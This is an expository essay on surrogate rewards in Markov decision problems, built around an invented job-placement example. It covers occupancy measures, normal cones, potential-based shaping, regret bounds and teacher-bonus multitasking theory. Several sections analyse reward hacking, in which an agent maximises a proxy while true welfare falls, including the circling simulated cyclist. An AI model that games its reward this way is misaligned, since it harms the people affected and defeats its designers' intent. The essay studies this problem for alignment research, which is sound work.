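# Unobserved welfare and surrogate rewards in sequential decision problems: when the substitute misleads

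## The problem: welfare that cannot be observed

A surrogate reward is an observable quantity that a designer tells an automated decision system (the agent) to maximise because the designer cannot observe what they care about (welfare). For instance, an employment agency wants the job seekers registered with it to have decent working lives. It cannot measure that, but it records every placement, so its matching software maximises placements. Similarly, medical researchers who want to know whether a drug keeps patients alive often measure its effect on blood pressure instead.

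Rewarding an agent for a surrogate instead of welfare often does no harm. But sometimes the agent scores very well on the surrogate while welfare falls, and the designer may be slow to notice because only the surrogate is recorded. Economists, medical statisticians and computer scientists have each worked on telling the harmless cases from the harmful ones in advance, mostly without reading one another's work.

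### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists speak of a value alignment problem when a system maximises an objective that differs from what people want. In the lecture slides *The social impact of algorithmic decision making*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2020) wrote that "One source of the 'value alignment' problem is lack of observability". The line comes from a two-sentence description of a proposed project with the computer scientist Rediet Abebe, titled "Multitasking, surrogate outcomes, and the alignment problem". The project would analyse regret, which here means roughly the welfare lost by maximising the wrong thing, using multitasking (the economic theory of workers who neglect whatever their bonus does not measure), surrogacy (the statistical theory of using early outcomes in place of late ones) and linear programming.

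The alignment project does not seem to have led to a finished paper. *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making* (Kasy, 2020), a set of slides for a meeting of the American Economic Association, gives the project's title without a description, next to a fairness paper by the same two authors that a 2021 conference had already accepted. At about that time, Kasy announced a seminar in Aix-Marseille and wrote that it was based on three projects, two of which had working papers. He listed only those two, so the third was presumably the alignment project.

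The idea reappears in a later chapter, Kasy's *The Political Economy of AI* (2024). Kasy argues that an AI system maximises a measurable objective and so ignores any consequences of its actions that cannot be measured. This problem gets worse as the algorithm gets better at optimising. He compares the designer's position to that of an employer writing a performance-pay contract, and concludes that unmeasured outcomes limit automated decision-making in ways that engineering cannot remove. That claim needs a closer look once the theory of omitted components is in place. The chapter's argument is verbal, with no regret analysis. Others have finished formal work on neighbouring questions. For example, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* models when optimising an incomplete proxy (the more common word for a surrogate) is counterproductive.

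### Four ways in which welfare goes unobserved

"Lack of observability" covers several situations, and a remedy for one of them can be useless for another.

Some components of welfare have no measure. Kasy gives the example of employment agencies that consider using machine learning to raise the share of proposed matches that end in employment. He argues that this, combined with penalties for jobseekers who turn a match down, might systematically put people into jobs for which they are over-qualified, so that their skills decay and their wages fall. Records of when people start jobs do not show whether their skills decay, and collecting more of these records would not help.

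In other cases somebody will measure the outcome eventually, but only after the agent has had to act. Patient mortality is the standard medical example. For the agency, the equivalent is whether a worker still has a good job ten years later. This is a milder problem than never recording the outcome, because the agency can check which early signs went with a good career among people it placed ten years ago, although it then has to assume that the connection still holds.

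A designer may also ask people to judge the results, but the judges may see only part of what happened. For example, a caseworker might rate job placements from the signed contract without ever visiting the workplace. The worker has the missing information. The agent's actions can affect both what the caseworker sees and what the worker gets, so a contract that only looks better can earn the same rating as a better job. Even without human judges, the agent's decisions can determine what anyone can observe. In Kasy's example, a bank learns about repayment only from applicants to whom it gave credit.

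Finally, the designer may have to infer welfare from behaviour. This is usual in economics, where a person's welfare is their utility, meaning how highly they rank what they get, and the evidence for utility is what they choose. Kasy (2023), in *Economics and Machine Learning*, presented a result with Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Roberto Colomboni that quantifies the resulting loss. A policymaker sets a tax x, between 0 and 1, on a good, and each person buys it if their willingness to pay, v, is at least x. Welfare is the tax revenue plus some weight times the buyer's surplus, v − x. The purchase shows only that v is at least x, so at a tax of 0.4 a buyer's surplus could be anything between 0 and 0.6.

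The policymaker can still learn a good tax by varying it and watching how many people buy at each level, but learning is slower than if welfare were observed. Whatever rule the policymaker uses, there is some sequence of T people for which the total shortfall against the best fixed tax grows at least as fast as T^(2/3). In ordinary bandit problems, where the decision-maker repeatedly chooses an option and sees the welfare it produces, the rate is T^(1/2). For a million people, these rates give 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants. The average shortfall per person still shrinks towards zero in this relatively easy case, because the policymaker has the right objective and the buyers choose freely.

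Inferring welfare from choices depends on the choices being free. If a jobseeker loses benefits by refusing an offer, acceptance shows only that the job is better than losing benefits. Kasy's extreme example is that forced labour would maximise the probability of employment. The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from what people do.

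### Unable to observe welfare, or unwilling to pursue it

All of this assumes a designer who wants welfare to be high, but many designers do not want this, or want it only for some people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish direct alignment, where a system's goals agree with its operator's, from social alignment, where they agree with the goals of society, including everyone the system affects. They illustrate the difference with two invented developers. Ted builds a tool for screening résumés, wants it free of racial bias, and leaves race out of the training data. The tool infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its decisions are still biased. Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement, finds that it sharply increases political polarisation, and leaves it unchanged.

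One way to sort such cases is to ask what the designer would do with a perfect measure of welfare. Ted would use it to rebuild his tool, whereas Mark already had, in effect, the information it would give him. A theory of good surrogates would therefore help only Ted, because only his problem comes from being unable to observe welfare.

Kasy thinks that Mark's case is the important one. His slides *The political economy of AI* (Kasy, 2023) contrast a "standard view", in which value alignment is a gap between human and machine objectives, with his own, in which the gap lies between the people who control the algorithm and the rest of society. The slides raise observability after that, introducing it with "additionally". His book *The Means of Prediction* (Kasy, 2025) goes further, arguing that conflicts of interest over who controls the objectives are the central issue, and that a feed which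 promotes outrage involves no optimisation error, since outrage is good for advertising profits. His slides about the book (Kasy, 2025) compare mis-specified objectives to multitasking, but put democratic control of the objectives under the heading "more important".

The economist David Autor (2026), in a review of *The Means of Prediction*, calls this reframing "almost self-evidently correct". On this reading, Facebook's algorithms do what their owner built them to do, and the harm to teenagers is not the owner's concern. Autor adds that Kasy does not fully settle whether the argument is specific to AI or applies to concentrated corporate power in general.

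The argument is persuasive for advertising-funded feeds, but it is less clear that it makes observability a minor issue. Suppose a citizens' assembly that cares only about jobseekers' welfare takes over the employment agency. It still has to pick a number for the software to maximise, and it has the same files as the previous management. Democratic control changes which surrogate people would prefer, and perhaps how much they spend on measurement, but it does not make skill decay visible. The two problems also overlap in practice, since a company that never surveys its users can truthfully report that it has no data on their well-being.

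Even a designer with the best intentions has to decide whose welfare counts. Kasy sets this out with the standard tools of welfare economics. Each individual i has a level of welfare Vᵢ, and a social welfare function F(V₁, …, Vₙ) combines the levels into one number. Somebody has to say who is on the list (foreigners, future generations, animals?) and whether Vᵢ stands for utility, for resources such as income and health, or for the options a person effectively has. Somebody also has to choose the weights. If ωᵢ is the amount by which F rises when Vᵢ rises by one unit, then a small change in policy alters social welfare by

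dF = Σᵢ ωᵢ dVᵢ.

A change in the matching rules might be worth 30 euros to a well-off jobseeker and cost a poor one 20 euros. With equal weights, social welfare rises by 10. If the poor jobseeker's euros count double, it falls by 10. Two designers who agree on everything the agent did can therefore disagree about whether a surrogate has failed, because they use different weights. The theory of surrogates only covers what happens once the weights are settled.

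### Definitions

The natural setting for that theory is a Markov decision problem. In each period the world is in some state s, and the agent takes an action a. The next state is s′ with probability P(s′|s, a), so the present state contains everything that matters for the future. A policy π is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. In chess, for example, most moves earn nothing in themselves and matter because they change the position. In a bandit problem, by contrast, an action does not affect the situation in which the agent takes the next one.

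The designer wants welfare, u(s, a), to be high in each period, but the agent maximises a surrogate, r(s, a). Since the agent receives only r, its behaviour would be the same whatever u was.

What a policy achieves depends on where it spends its time. The occupancy measure φ(s, a) is the long-run share of periods in which the world is in state s and the agent takes action a. These shares are never negative and they add up to 1. They also have to balance, because in the long run the world enters each state as often as it is there:

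Σₐ φ(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ φ(s, a) P(s′|s, a), for every state s′.

Average welfare per period is then Σ φ(s, a) u(s, a), and the average surrogate is Σ φ(s, a) r(s, a), with both sums running over all pairs of state and action. This assumes that the averages do not depend on the starting state. With discounting, φ becomes a share that gives later periods less weight, and the balance condition gains a term for the starting state. Both averages and the constraints are linear in φ, so choosing the best policy is a linear programme, which is presumably the connection Kasy and Abebe had in mind.

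Let φᵘ be the occupancy measure of the policy that is best for welfare, and φʳ that of the policy that is best for the surrogate. Regret is the difference in welfare between them:

Regret = Σ φᵘ(s, a) u(s, a) − Σ φʳ(s, a) u(s, a).

Regret as defined here is zero when maximising the surrogate also maximises welfare, and positive otherwise. In the bandit literature, including the tax example above, regret also includes the cost of learning how the world works. This definition excludes that cost because the agent knows the transition probabilities and maximises r perfectly, so any loss of welfare is due to the surrogate.

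### A job-placement system

The employment agency can now have numbers. They are invented, and there are few enough of them to check by hand.

A person is unemployed (U), in a poor match (P) or in a good match (G). The agent acts only when the person is unemployed, choosing either "fast" or "slow". With "fast" it places the person at once, always in a poor match. With "slow" it waits for a good match, which it finds with probability 1/2 each period. Poor matches end with probability 1/2 each period and good ones with probability 1/10, and the person is then unemployed again. Welfare per period is 0 in U, 1 in P and 3 in G.

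The agency sees placements rather than these welfare levels, so the surrogate is the expected number of placements: 1 for choosing fast in U, 1/2 for choosing slow in U, and 0 in every other case.

Under the fast policy, the balance condition requires the flow out of unemployment, φ(U), to equal the flow out of poor matches, φ(P)/2. The person therefore spends 2/3 of the time in P and 1/3 in U. Under the slow policy, φ(U)/2 must equal φ(G)/10, so the person spends five times as much time in G as in U.

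| Policy | Time in U | Time in P | Time in G | Placements per period | Welfare per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Slow | 1/6 | 0 | 5/6 | 1/12 | 5/2 |

Choosing between fast and slow at random gives averages between these rows. The fast policy therefore maximizes the surrogate, with four times as many placements as the slow policy, while the slow policy maximizes welfare. Regret is 5/2 − 2/3 = 11/6 per period, nearly three quarters of the available welfare.

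Taken individually, each placement raises a person's welfare, either from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 3. An auditor who went through the agency's files, even with access to everyone's welfare, would find that it rose after every placement and might reasonably conclude that more placements are better. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 talk, warns against this sort of inference because a correlation between surrogate and target does not establish whether the target will keep improving once someone optimises the surrogate.

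Maximising placements encourages churn. A poor match lasts two periods on average and yields 2 units of welfare before it ends, while a good match lasts ten periods and yields 30. Short jobs nonetheless raise the placement count, because each one soon puts the worker back in the queue for another placement. In the long run, the number of placements per period must equal the number of jobs that end per period, since nobody can keep entering jobs faster than they leave them. An agent that maximises placements here therefore behaves exactly as if the agency had asked it to maximise job losses.

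The example favors slow a little, because good matches are better per period as well as longer-lasting. Someone who could see welfare but looked only one period ahead would already prefer slow, because its expected welfare next period is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, against 1 for fast. To isolate the effect of churn, suppose that both kinds of job are worth 1 per period and differ only in how long they last. Fast now looks better one period ahead (1 against 1/2), but slow is still better in the long run (5/6 against 2/3) because the person spends half as much time out of work.

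## When maximising the surrogate also maximises welfare

Placements were a bad surrogate for job seekers' welfare, but some equally crude surrogates work. Suppose the agency rewards its software for the share of time that people are employed, in any job. This surrogate counts a poor match as highly as a good one. But the slow policy keeps people employed for more of the time, so software that maximises the surrogate chooses that policy, and regret is zero.

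Whether maximising the surrogate also maximises welfare therefore depends both on how closely the surrogate resembles welfare and on what the agent is able to do. The occupancy measure makes the second factor easy to draw.

### Choosing a policy is a linear programme

The average of any reward is linear in φ, so a policy whose occupancy measure lies halfway between those of two other policies earns an average halfway between theirs. The agent's problem is to maximise the average surrogate, subject to the balance condition and to the shares being non-negative and adding up to 1. *Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (2019) gives the programme in this form. *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual* (2019) credits the idea to Manne (1960).

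Since all the restrictions on φ are linear, the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, like a cube. *Online Learning in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2017) points out that every corner comes from a policy that never randomises. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some corner, so the agent can maximise r without randomising.

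With only fast and slow to choose from, the agency's polytope is a line segment, which is too simple to show much. So let the agency have a third option, "idle", which leaves the person unemployed for the period. Write p for the share of time the person spends in poor matches and g for the share in good ones. The balance condition determines everything else. To sustain these shares, the agency must choose fast in a share p/2 of all periods and slow in a share g/5. It idles in whatever time remains, and since that time cannot be negative,

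3p/2 + 6g/5 ≤ 1.

Together with p ≥ 0 and g ≥ 0, this gives a triangle with corners idle at (0, 0), fast at (2/3, 0) and slow at (0, 5/6). An agent that tosses a fair coin between fast and slow whenever the person is unemployed ends up two-thirds of the way along the edge from fast to slow. It is closer to slow because a period of slow leads on average to five periods of work, and a period of fast to only two.

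Every reward discussed so far is a linear function of p and g:

| Reward | Average per period | Best corner |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | p + 3g | Slow |
| Placements | p/2 + g/10 | Fast |
| Share of time employed | p + g | Slow |

### The exact condition for zero regret

Regret is zero exactly when no achievable φ gives more welfare than φʳ, the occupancy measure that the agent reaches by maximising r. Mathematicians have a name for the set of all rewards with that property, the normal cone of the polytope at φʳ:

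N(φʳ) = { w : Σ φʳ(s, a) w(s, a) ≥ Σ φ(s, a) w(s, a) for every achievable φ }.

So regret is zero if and only if u belongs to N(φʳ). The surrogate r already belongs to it, since φʳ maximises r. Zero regret therefore requires only that φʳ also maximise u, and the two rewards can otherwise differ.

With p along the bottom of the triangle and g up the side, each reward is an arrow. Welfare points in the direction (1, 3), the employed share in the direction (1, 1), and placements in the direction (1/2, 1/10), so their slopes are 3, 1 and 0.2. Maximising a reward means going as far as possible in the direction of its arrow without leaving the triangle. The long edge runs from fast, at the bottom right, to slow, at the top left, and the arrow at right angles to it has a slope of 0.8. Among arrows that point up and to the right, those steeper than this lead to slow and those shallower lead to fast.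 Maximising the employed share therefore leads to slow, as maximising welfare does, while maximising placements leads to fast.

The normal cone at slow runs from this slope of 0.8 round to an arrow that points directly left, an angle of about 141 degrees in this drawing. It is wide because the corner is sharp, and at a sharp corner a designer can get the surrogate badly wrong without doing harm. At a blunt corner, where many slightly different policies are close to optimal, a small error can change which policy is best, although the loss is then often small too.

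Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use the same cone to work backwards from a person's behaviour to the rewards that would make it optimal. A wide cone makes their task harder because many rewards fit the same behaviour, including uninformative ones such as a constant reward, under which every behaviour is optimal. But a wide cone helps the designer of a surrogate, because many different surrogates can make the welfare-maximising behaviour optimal.

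If several occupancy measures maximise r, the agent may choose any of them, so the designer is guaranteed zero regret only if u lies in the normal cone at every one. For example, every policy maximises a constant surrogate, including the one with the lowest welfare.

### A small change in the surrogate can change everything

Suppose the agency's managers like counting placements but are willing to mix in some weight on employment, so the surrogate becomes placements plus λ times the employed share. Its average is

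- 1/3 + 2λ/3 under the fast policy,
- 1/12 + 5λ/6 under the slow policy.

Slow scores higher when λ/6 exceeds 1/4, that is, when λ exceeds 1.5. Idle scores zero, so it never scores highest. Regret is therefore 11/6 when λ is below 1.5 and zero when λ is above it. At exactly 1.5 the two policies tie, and welfare could be anything from 2/3 to 5/2.

A cautious agency that raised λ from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1 would see no change in its software's behaviour. It might conclude that employment was the wrong thing to add, when it had only added too little. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) contains a triangle of this kind for a different problem. In that problem, turning the surrogate's arrow slightly past the perpendicular to one edge moves the agent from the best corner to the worst.

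### Why potential-based shaping is harmless

The normal cone depends on the transition probabilities, which a designer may not know well. However, one kind of change to a reward is safe whatever those probabilities are. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* while studying reward shaping, which gives a learning agent extra rewards as hints.

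Rewards added as hints can mislead a learner. In lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen's simplified version gives a penalty of 1 for every step and a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal. One step forward and one step back then give a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1, and the cyclist can repeat this forever.

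The remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent moves away from the goal. The designer gives each state s a number h(s), called its potential, and the agent receives an extra h(s′) − h(s) whenever the world moves from s to s′. If each step towards the goal raises the potential by 3, a step forward and a step back earn 3 − 3 = 0 in extra reward, and the cyclist is left with the penalty for two wasted steps. Over T periods the intermediate terms cancel, so the total extra reward is h(s_T) − h(s₀). This stays bounded as T grows, so the extra reward per period shrinks to zero under every policy.

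The occupancy measure gives the same result in one line. The expected shaping reward for taking action a in state s is

D_h(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) h(s′) − h(s),

and its long-run average is

Σₛ,ₐ φ(s, a) D_h(s, a) = Σₛ′ h(s′) [ Σₛ,ₐ φ(s, a) P(s′|s, a) − Σₐ φ(s′, a) ] = 0.

The bracket is zero by the balance condition.

Ng and colleagues worked with discounting, where the extra reward is γh(s′) − h(s) for a discount factor γ. Its discounted total is −h(s₀) under every policy, so again the ranking does not change. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a loop can still earn shaping reward, contrary to how the result is sometimes described. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of −10 in every state, each step earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, whether or not the agent is in a loop. Every policy earns the same, so none gains an advantage.

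For the employment agency, shaping with h equal to 1 in both kinds of job and 0 in unemployment gives the software 1 for each placement and takes away 1 each time a job ends. Adding this to the employed share leaves the best policy unchanged and may help the software learn faster, because each placement changes its reward immediately. The shaping term would be useless on its own because it averages zero under every policy. The problem with the original surrogate was that it rewarded placements but deducted nothing when jobs ended.

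Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the designer assumes nothing further about the transitions or the original reward, potential-based additions are the only ones guaranteed to preserve the best policies, apart from those that multiply the whole reward by a positive number. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes shaping geometrically. Projecting a reward onto the directions in which the polytope extends removes exactly the potential-based part, along with any redistribution of reward among next states that leaves each action's expected reward unchanged.

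In a known environment the designer has more freedom. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how the normal cone breaks up into shaping terms and terms for actions the policy never takes. In the present notation, w belongs to N(φʳ) exactly when, for some constant c and potential h,

w(s, a) = c + D_h(s, a) − k(s, a),

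where the penalty k is never negative and is zero wherever φʳ(s, a) > 0. It is easy to see that this is enough. The shaping term averages to zero, so the average of w is c minus the average penalty, and φʳ is a policy that pays no penalty. That every member of the cone has this form follows from the duality theory of linear programming.

For the agency, each penalty is the average reward lost by departing once from the slow policy. Under that policy, welfare averages 5/2 per period. Choosing fast once takes three periods on average, one unemployed and two in a poor match. It yields 2 units of welfare over those periods, compared with 7.5 under slow, so the penalty for fast is 5.5. The penalty for one idle period is 2.5. Both penalties are positive, so welfare lies in the cone at slow. With placements as the reward, choosing fast once yields 1 over the three periods, compared with 1/4 under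 slow. The penalty would have to be −3/4, so placements lie outside the cone.

This extra freedom disappears when the environment changes. Suppose that in a recession the slow option finds a good match with probability 1/10 per period instead of 1/2. People are then employed only half the time under the slow policy, but still 2/3 of the time under the fast one, so software that maximises the employed share switches to fast. Welfare is 3/2 under slow and 2/3 under fast, so the same surrogate that had zero regret before the recession now has a regret of 5/6.

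Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version of this for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a reward carries over to new transition laws and constraints only if it equals the true one up to a constant. This is compatible with shaping because their rewards depend on states and actions, and a shaping term written in that form includes the old transition probabilities. An agency that pays when a placement happens and charges when a job ends is therefore safe in any labour market, but one that pays the amounts it would have expected before the recession is not.

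### A bound on regret

Zero regret is more than most designers can hope for, and they would often settle for a small loss. The cancellation of shaping terms gives a simple upper limit. Choose any α > 0 and any potential h, and define the part of welfare that the surrogate and the shaping fail to capture:

d(s, a) = u(s, a) − α r(s, a) − D_h(s, a).

Substitute u = αr + D_h + d into the definition of regret:

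Regret = α Σ (φᵘ − φʳ) r + Σ (φᵘ − φʳ) D_h + Σ (φᵘ − φʳ) d.

The term in r cannot be positive, because φʳ maximises the average of r. The term in D_h is zero, since shaping averages to zero under both policies. What remains is the difference between two weighted averages of d. Any weighted average of d lies between its smallest and its largest value, so

Regret ≤ max d(s, a) − min d(s, a).

The bound includes the factor α because the units of the surrogate are arbitrary. With α = 1 and no shaping, it reduces to the familiar argument that if the surrogate is within ε of welfare everywhere, maximising it loses at most 2ε of welfare per period. John Wentworth made this argument in a comment on a blog post that introduced the paper *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. He then objected that in the standard real-world failures, the surrogate is far from welfare once people change their behaviour,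 as when a bounty on dead snakes led people to farm snakes. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the bound above, since a single state with a large error makes the spread large even if no good policy ever visits that state. Shaping helps only when the error cancels over a sequence of states.

The designer cannot observe u, and so cannot calculate d. But if the designer is confident that d lies between two limits, regret is at most the distance between them. A designer who has several candidate welfare functions can also look at the worst regret among them, which is one way to test a surrogate.

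The employed share shows how loose the bound can be. Without shaping, d is 0 in unemployment, 1 − α in a poor match and 3 − α in a good one. The two kinds of match differ by 2 for any α, so the spread is at least 2, and α = 2 achieves this. The true regret is zero, but the bound guarantees only that it is at most 2, which is nearly worthless when the best policy yields 5/2.

Shaping improves the bound somewhat. With α = 3 and a potential h of 4/3 in the poor match and zero elsewhere, d is −4/3 for choosing fast and for being in a poor match, and 0 otherwise, so the spread falls to 4/3. No other choice of α and h does better, because for every α, two corners of the triangle have averages of u − αr that differ by at least 4/3, and shaping cannot change those averages.

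If the agency gives up the idle option, the bound reaches zero (with α = 11 and potentials of 0, 20/3 and 40/3 in unemployment, poor matches and good matches). The remaining policies lie on a line segment, so any surrogate that is higher at the better end ranks them all correctly. With idle available, the sizes of the surrogate's gaps between the corners also matter. From idle to fast, welfare and the employed share both rise by 2/3, but from fast to slow, welfare rises by 11/6 and the employed share by only 1/6. Both are highest at slow, so the agent still ends there. The bound is larger than the true regret because it counts disagreements about policies that the agent does not end up using. A small spread is therefore sufficient but not necessary for low regret.

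### Demanding that welfare never falls

A spread of zero means that the surrogate ranks all policies exactly as welfare does. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) considers a condition that looks weaker. It calls two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the average of one and lowers the average of the other. An unhackable surrogate may give equal value to policies that differ in welfare, but welfare never falls when the surrogate rises.

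Their main result is that this demand is hardly milder over all stochastic policies (those that may randomise), because a surrogate can meet it in only two ways. Either the surrogate is equivalent to welfare, meaning that both rank all policies identically, or one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same average.

The triangle shows why. Any point inside it lies on two lines, one along which the surrogate is constant and another along which welfare is constant. Unless the lines coincide, they divide the area around the point into four wedges, and in one of these the surrogate is higher than at the point and welfare is lower. Because the point is in the interior, a small enough move into any wedge stays inside the triangle, where every occupancy measure belongs to some policy. The lines coincide only if the two arrows are parallel. If the arrows point the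 same way, the rewards are equivalent, and if they point in opposite directions, any increase in the surrogate lowers welfare.

Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds if we consider only policies within any fixed distance, however small, of the surrogate's maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Near the slow corner, there is still a small triangle inside which two lines can cross.

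The employed share fails this demand even though its regret is zero. An agency that mixes the slow and idle policies so that people are in good matches half the time has an employed share of 1/2 and welfare of 3/2. Switching to the fast policy raises the employed share to 2/3 but lowers welfare to 2/3. Switching from fast to slow then raises the employed share to 5/6 and welfare to 5/2. If software learned along this route, its surrogate would improve at each step, but job seekers would be much worse off under the fast policy than before or after it.

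More surrogates are unhackable when the set of policies is finite. Suppose the agency can only idle, go fast or go slow, with no randomising. The surrogate, the share of time in good matches, is then 0, 0 and 5/6 respectively, while welfare is 0, 2/3 and 5/2. This surrogate does not distinguish idle from fast, but it is unhackable because it never reverses welfare's ranking of two policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any welfare function and any finite set of policies with at least two different occupancy measures, there is an unhackable surrogate that is neither trivial nor equivalent to welfare. The proof gradually changes the welfare function until the order of some pair of policies reverses. The pair must tie before it reverses, and the reward function at that point is the required surrogate.

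Although such a surrogate exists, it may be hard to guess. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning the attic alone is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, the designer can leave out details that together matter less than any one of the details left in.

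They conclude that reward functions learned from human feedback are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". This goes too far for an agent that reaches the maximum. Such an agent needs only a surrogate whose best policy is also best for welfare, and a hackable surrogate can meet that condition. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur. But they have good reason to be strict, because learning algorithms in large problems often stop short of the maximum, after passing through policies that nobody can predict. A guarantee about the best policy doesn't protect the people affected by these earlier ones. Whether a designer can do better by stopping the optimisation early depends on which policies the algorithm passes through.

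### Why a positive correlation is not enough

In practice, designers rarely know the polytope. They often have evidence that the surrogate and welfare are positively correlated, but that correlation establishes neither that the surrogate is unhackable nor that maximising it is good for welfare.

Another possible surrogate is placements plus 1.4 times the employed share. Its averages under the idle, fast and slow policies are 0, 1.267 and 1.25, while welfare is 0, 0.667 and 2.5. The correlation across the three policies is about 0.7, which many analysts would consider strong, but it arises mostly because both numbers are low when the agency does nothing. Moving from slow to fast raises the surrogate slightly but lowers welfare, so maximising the surrogate selects fast and the regret is the full 11/6.

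A more careful measure of similarity has the same weakness. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) projects both rewards onto the directions in which the polytope extends and takes the angle between them. An angle of zero means that the rewards rank all policies identically. If the angle is below 90 degrees, a small step from the interior in the surrogate's direction also raises welfare. Once the agent reaches the boundary, however, it has to follow an edge, along which welfare may fall. In the agency's case, the angle only changes from about 53 degrees at λ = 1.4 to about 51 degrees at λ = 1.6, but regret drops from 11/6 to zero.

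Ordinary records are even less informative, because they cover only the policies that someone has tried. Suppose the agency has never used the slow option and has varied only how often it idles and how often it places people fast. In its records g is always zero, placements equal p/2 and welfare equals p, so placements have a perfect positive correlation with welfare. Another surrogate, time in good matches minus time in poor ones, equals −p in the same records, so it has a perfect negative correlation with welfare. Yet maximising this second surrogate would lead the software to the slow policy, with zero regret, while maximising placements would keep it on the fast one.

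## Surrogates that leave out part of welfare

Many surrogates accurately measure part of welfare but leave out too much of the rest. A school can test arithmetic but not curiosity. A hospital's count of deaths among its surgical patients leaves out the patients it turned away. Economists, originally studying human employees, worked out how rewarding an agent for the measured part of welfare affects the unmeasured part.

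### A teacher with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect skills the tests left out, such as creative thinking and good writing.

In the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking. These efforts are worth B(t₁, t₂) to the school and cost the teacher C(t₁, t₂). The school cannot measure thinking skills. It observes only a test score, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is noise with variance σ², and it pays the teacher a fixed salary plus a bonus of b per point.

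The teacher dislikes risk, and a bonus makes pay depend partly on luck. Under the model's assumptions, this risk is as bad for the teacher as losing ½ρb²σ² in salary, where ρ measures risk aversion. The salary itself only moves money from the school to the teacher, so the best bonus is the one that maximises their joint surplus,

B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½ρb²σ²,

given that the teacher will choose the efforts. Joint surplus is welfare here, and the test score is the surrogate.

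Teachers enjoy some of their work, so they put effort into teaching thinking skills even without a bonus. They increase effort on each task until its marginal cost equals the marginal bonus, so C₁ = b and C₂ = 0 (subscripts denote partial derivatives).

A higher bonus raises t₁. If C₁₂ is positive, work on basic skills makes work on thinking skills more costly, and t₂ falls by C₁₂/C₂₂ for each unit that t₁ rises. An extra unit of t₁ is therefore worth only B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ to the school. Setting the derivative of the joint surplus to zero gives the best bonus:

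b = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + ρσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the same expression by taking a formula for any number of tasks and letting the noise in the second task's measure become infinite.

Some invented numbers show how the bonus behaves. Let a unit of effort on either task be worth 1 to the school, and let the teacher's cost be

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k t₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂.

The last two terms represent the enjoyment of moderate work. The number k measures how strongly the tasks compete for the teacher's energy. At k = 0 the tasks are independent, and as k approaches 1 they become perfect substitutes, so only total effort matters. When k is negative, they are complements, so work on one makes the other easier. The best bonus is (1 − k)/(1 + ρσ²(1 − k²)).

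| k | Best bonus, exact test (ρσ² = 0) | Best bonus, noisy test (ρσ² = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Even with an exact test, the best bonus falls to zero as the tasks become closer substitutes. When k = 0.5, a school that ignored thinking skills would set the bonus at 1, the full value of each point. The teacher would then put 2 units of effort into basic skills and none into thinking skills, for a joint surplus of 2. With no bonus, the teacher would put 2/3 of a unit into each, and the surplus would also be 2. The best bonus, 0.5, raises the surplus only to about 2.17.

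If thinking skills are worth twice as much as basic skills, the best bonus for an exact test is 1 − 2k, which is zero at k = 0.5. Above that value, the school would want to fine teachers for good scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an agent who can freely lower the measured result would do so to avoid the fine, so the best bonus is then zero even though the measure is perfectly reliable.

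They prove a starker result for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. How hard the builder finds the work depends only on the total hours. The best contract then pays a fixed fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. On a fixed fee, the builder works until the work stops being pleasant and is willing to divide the time however the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to spend all of that time on meeting the deadline.

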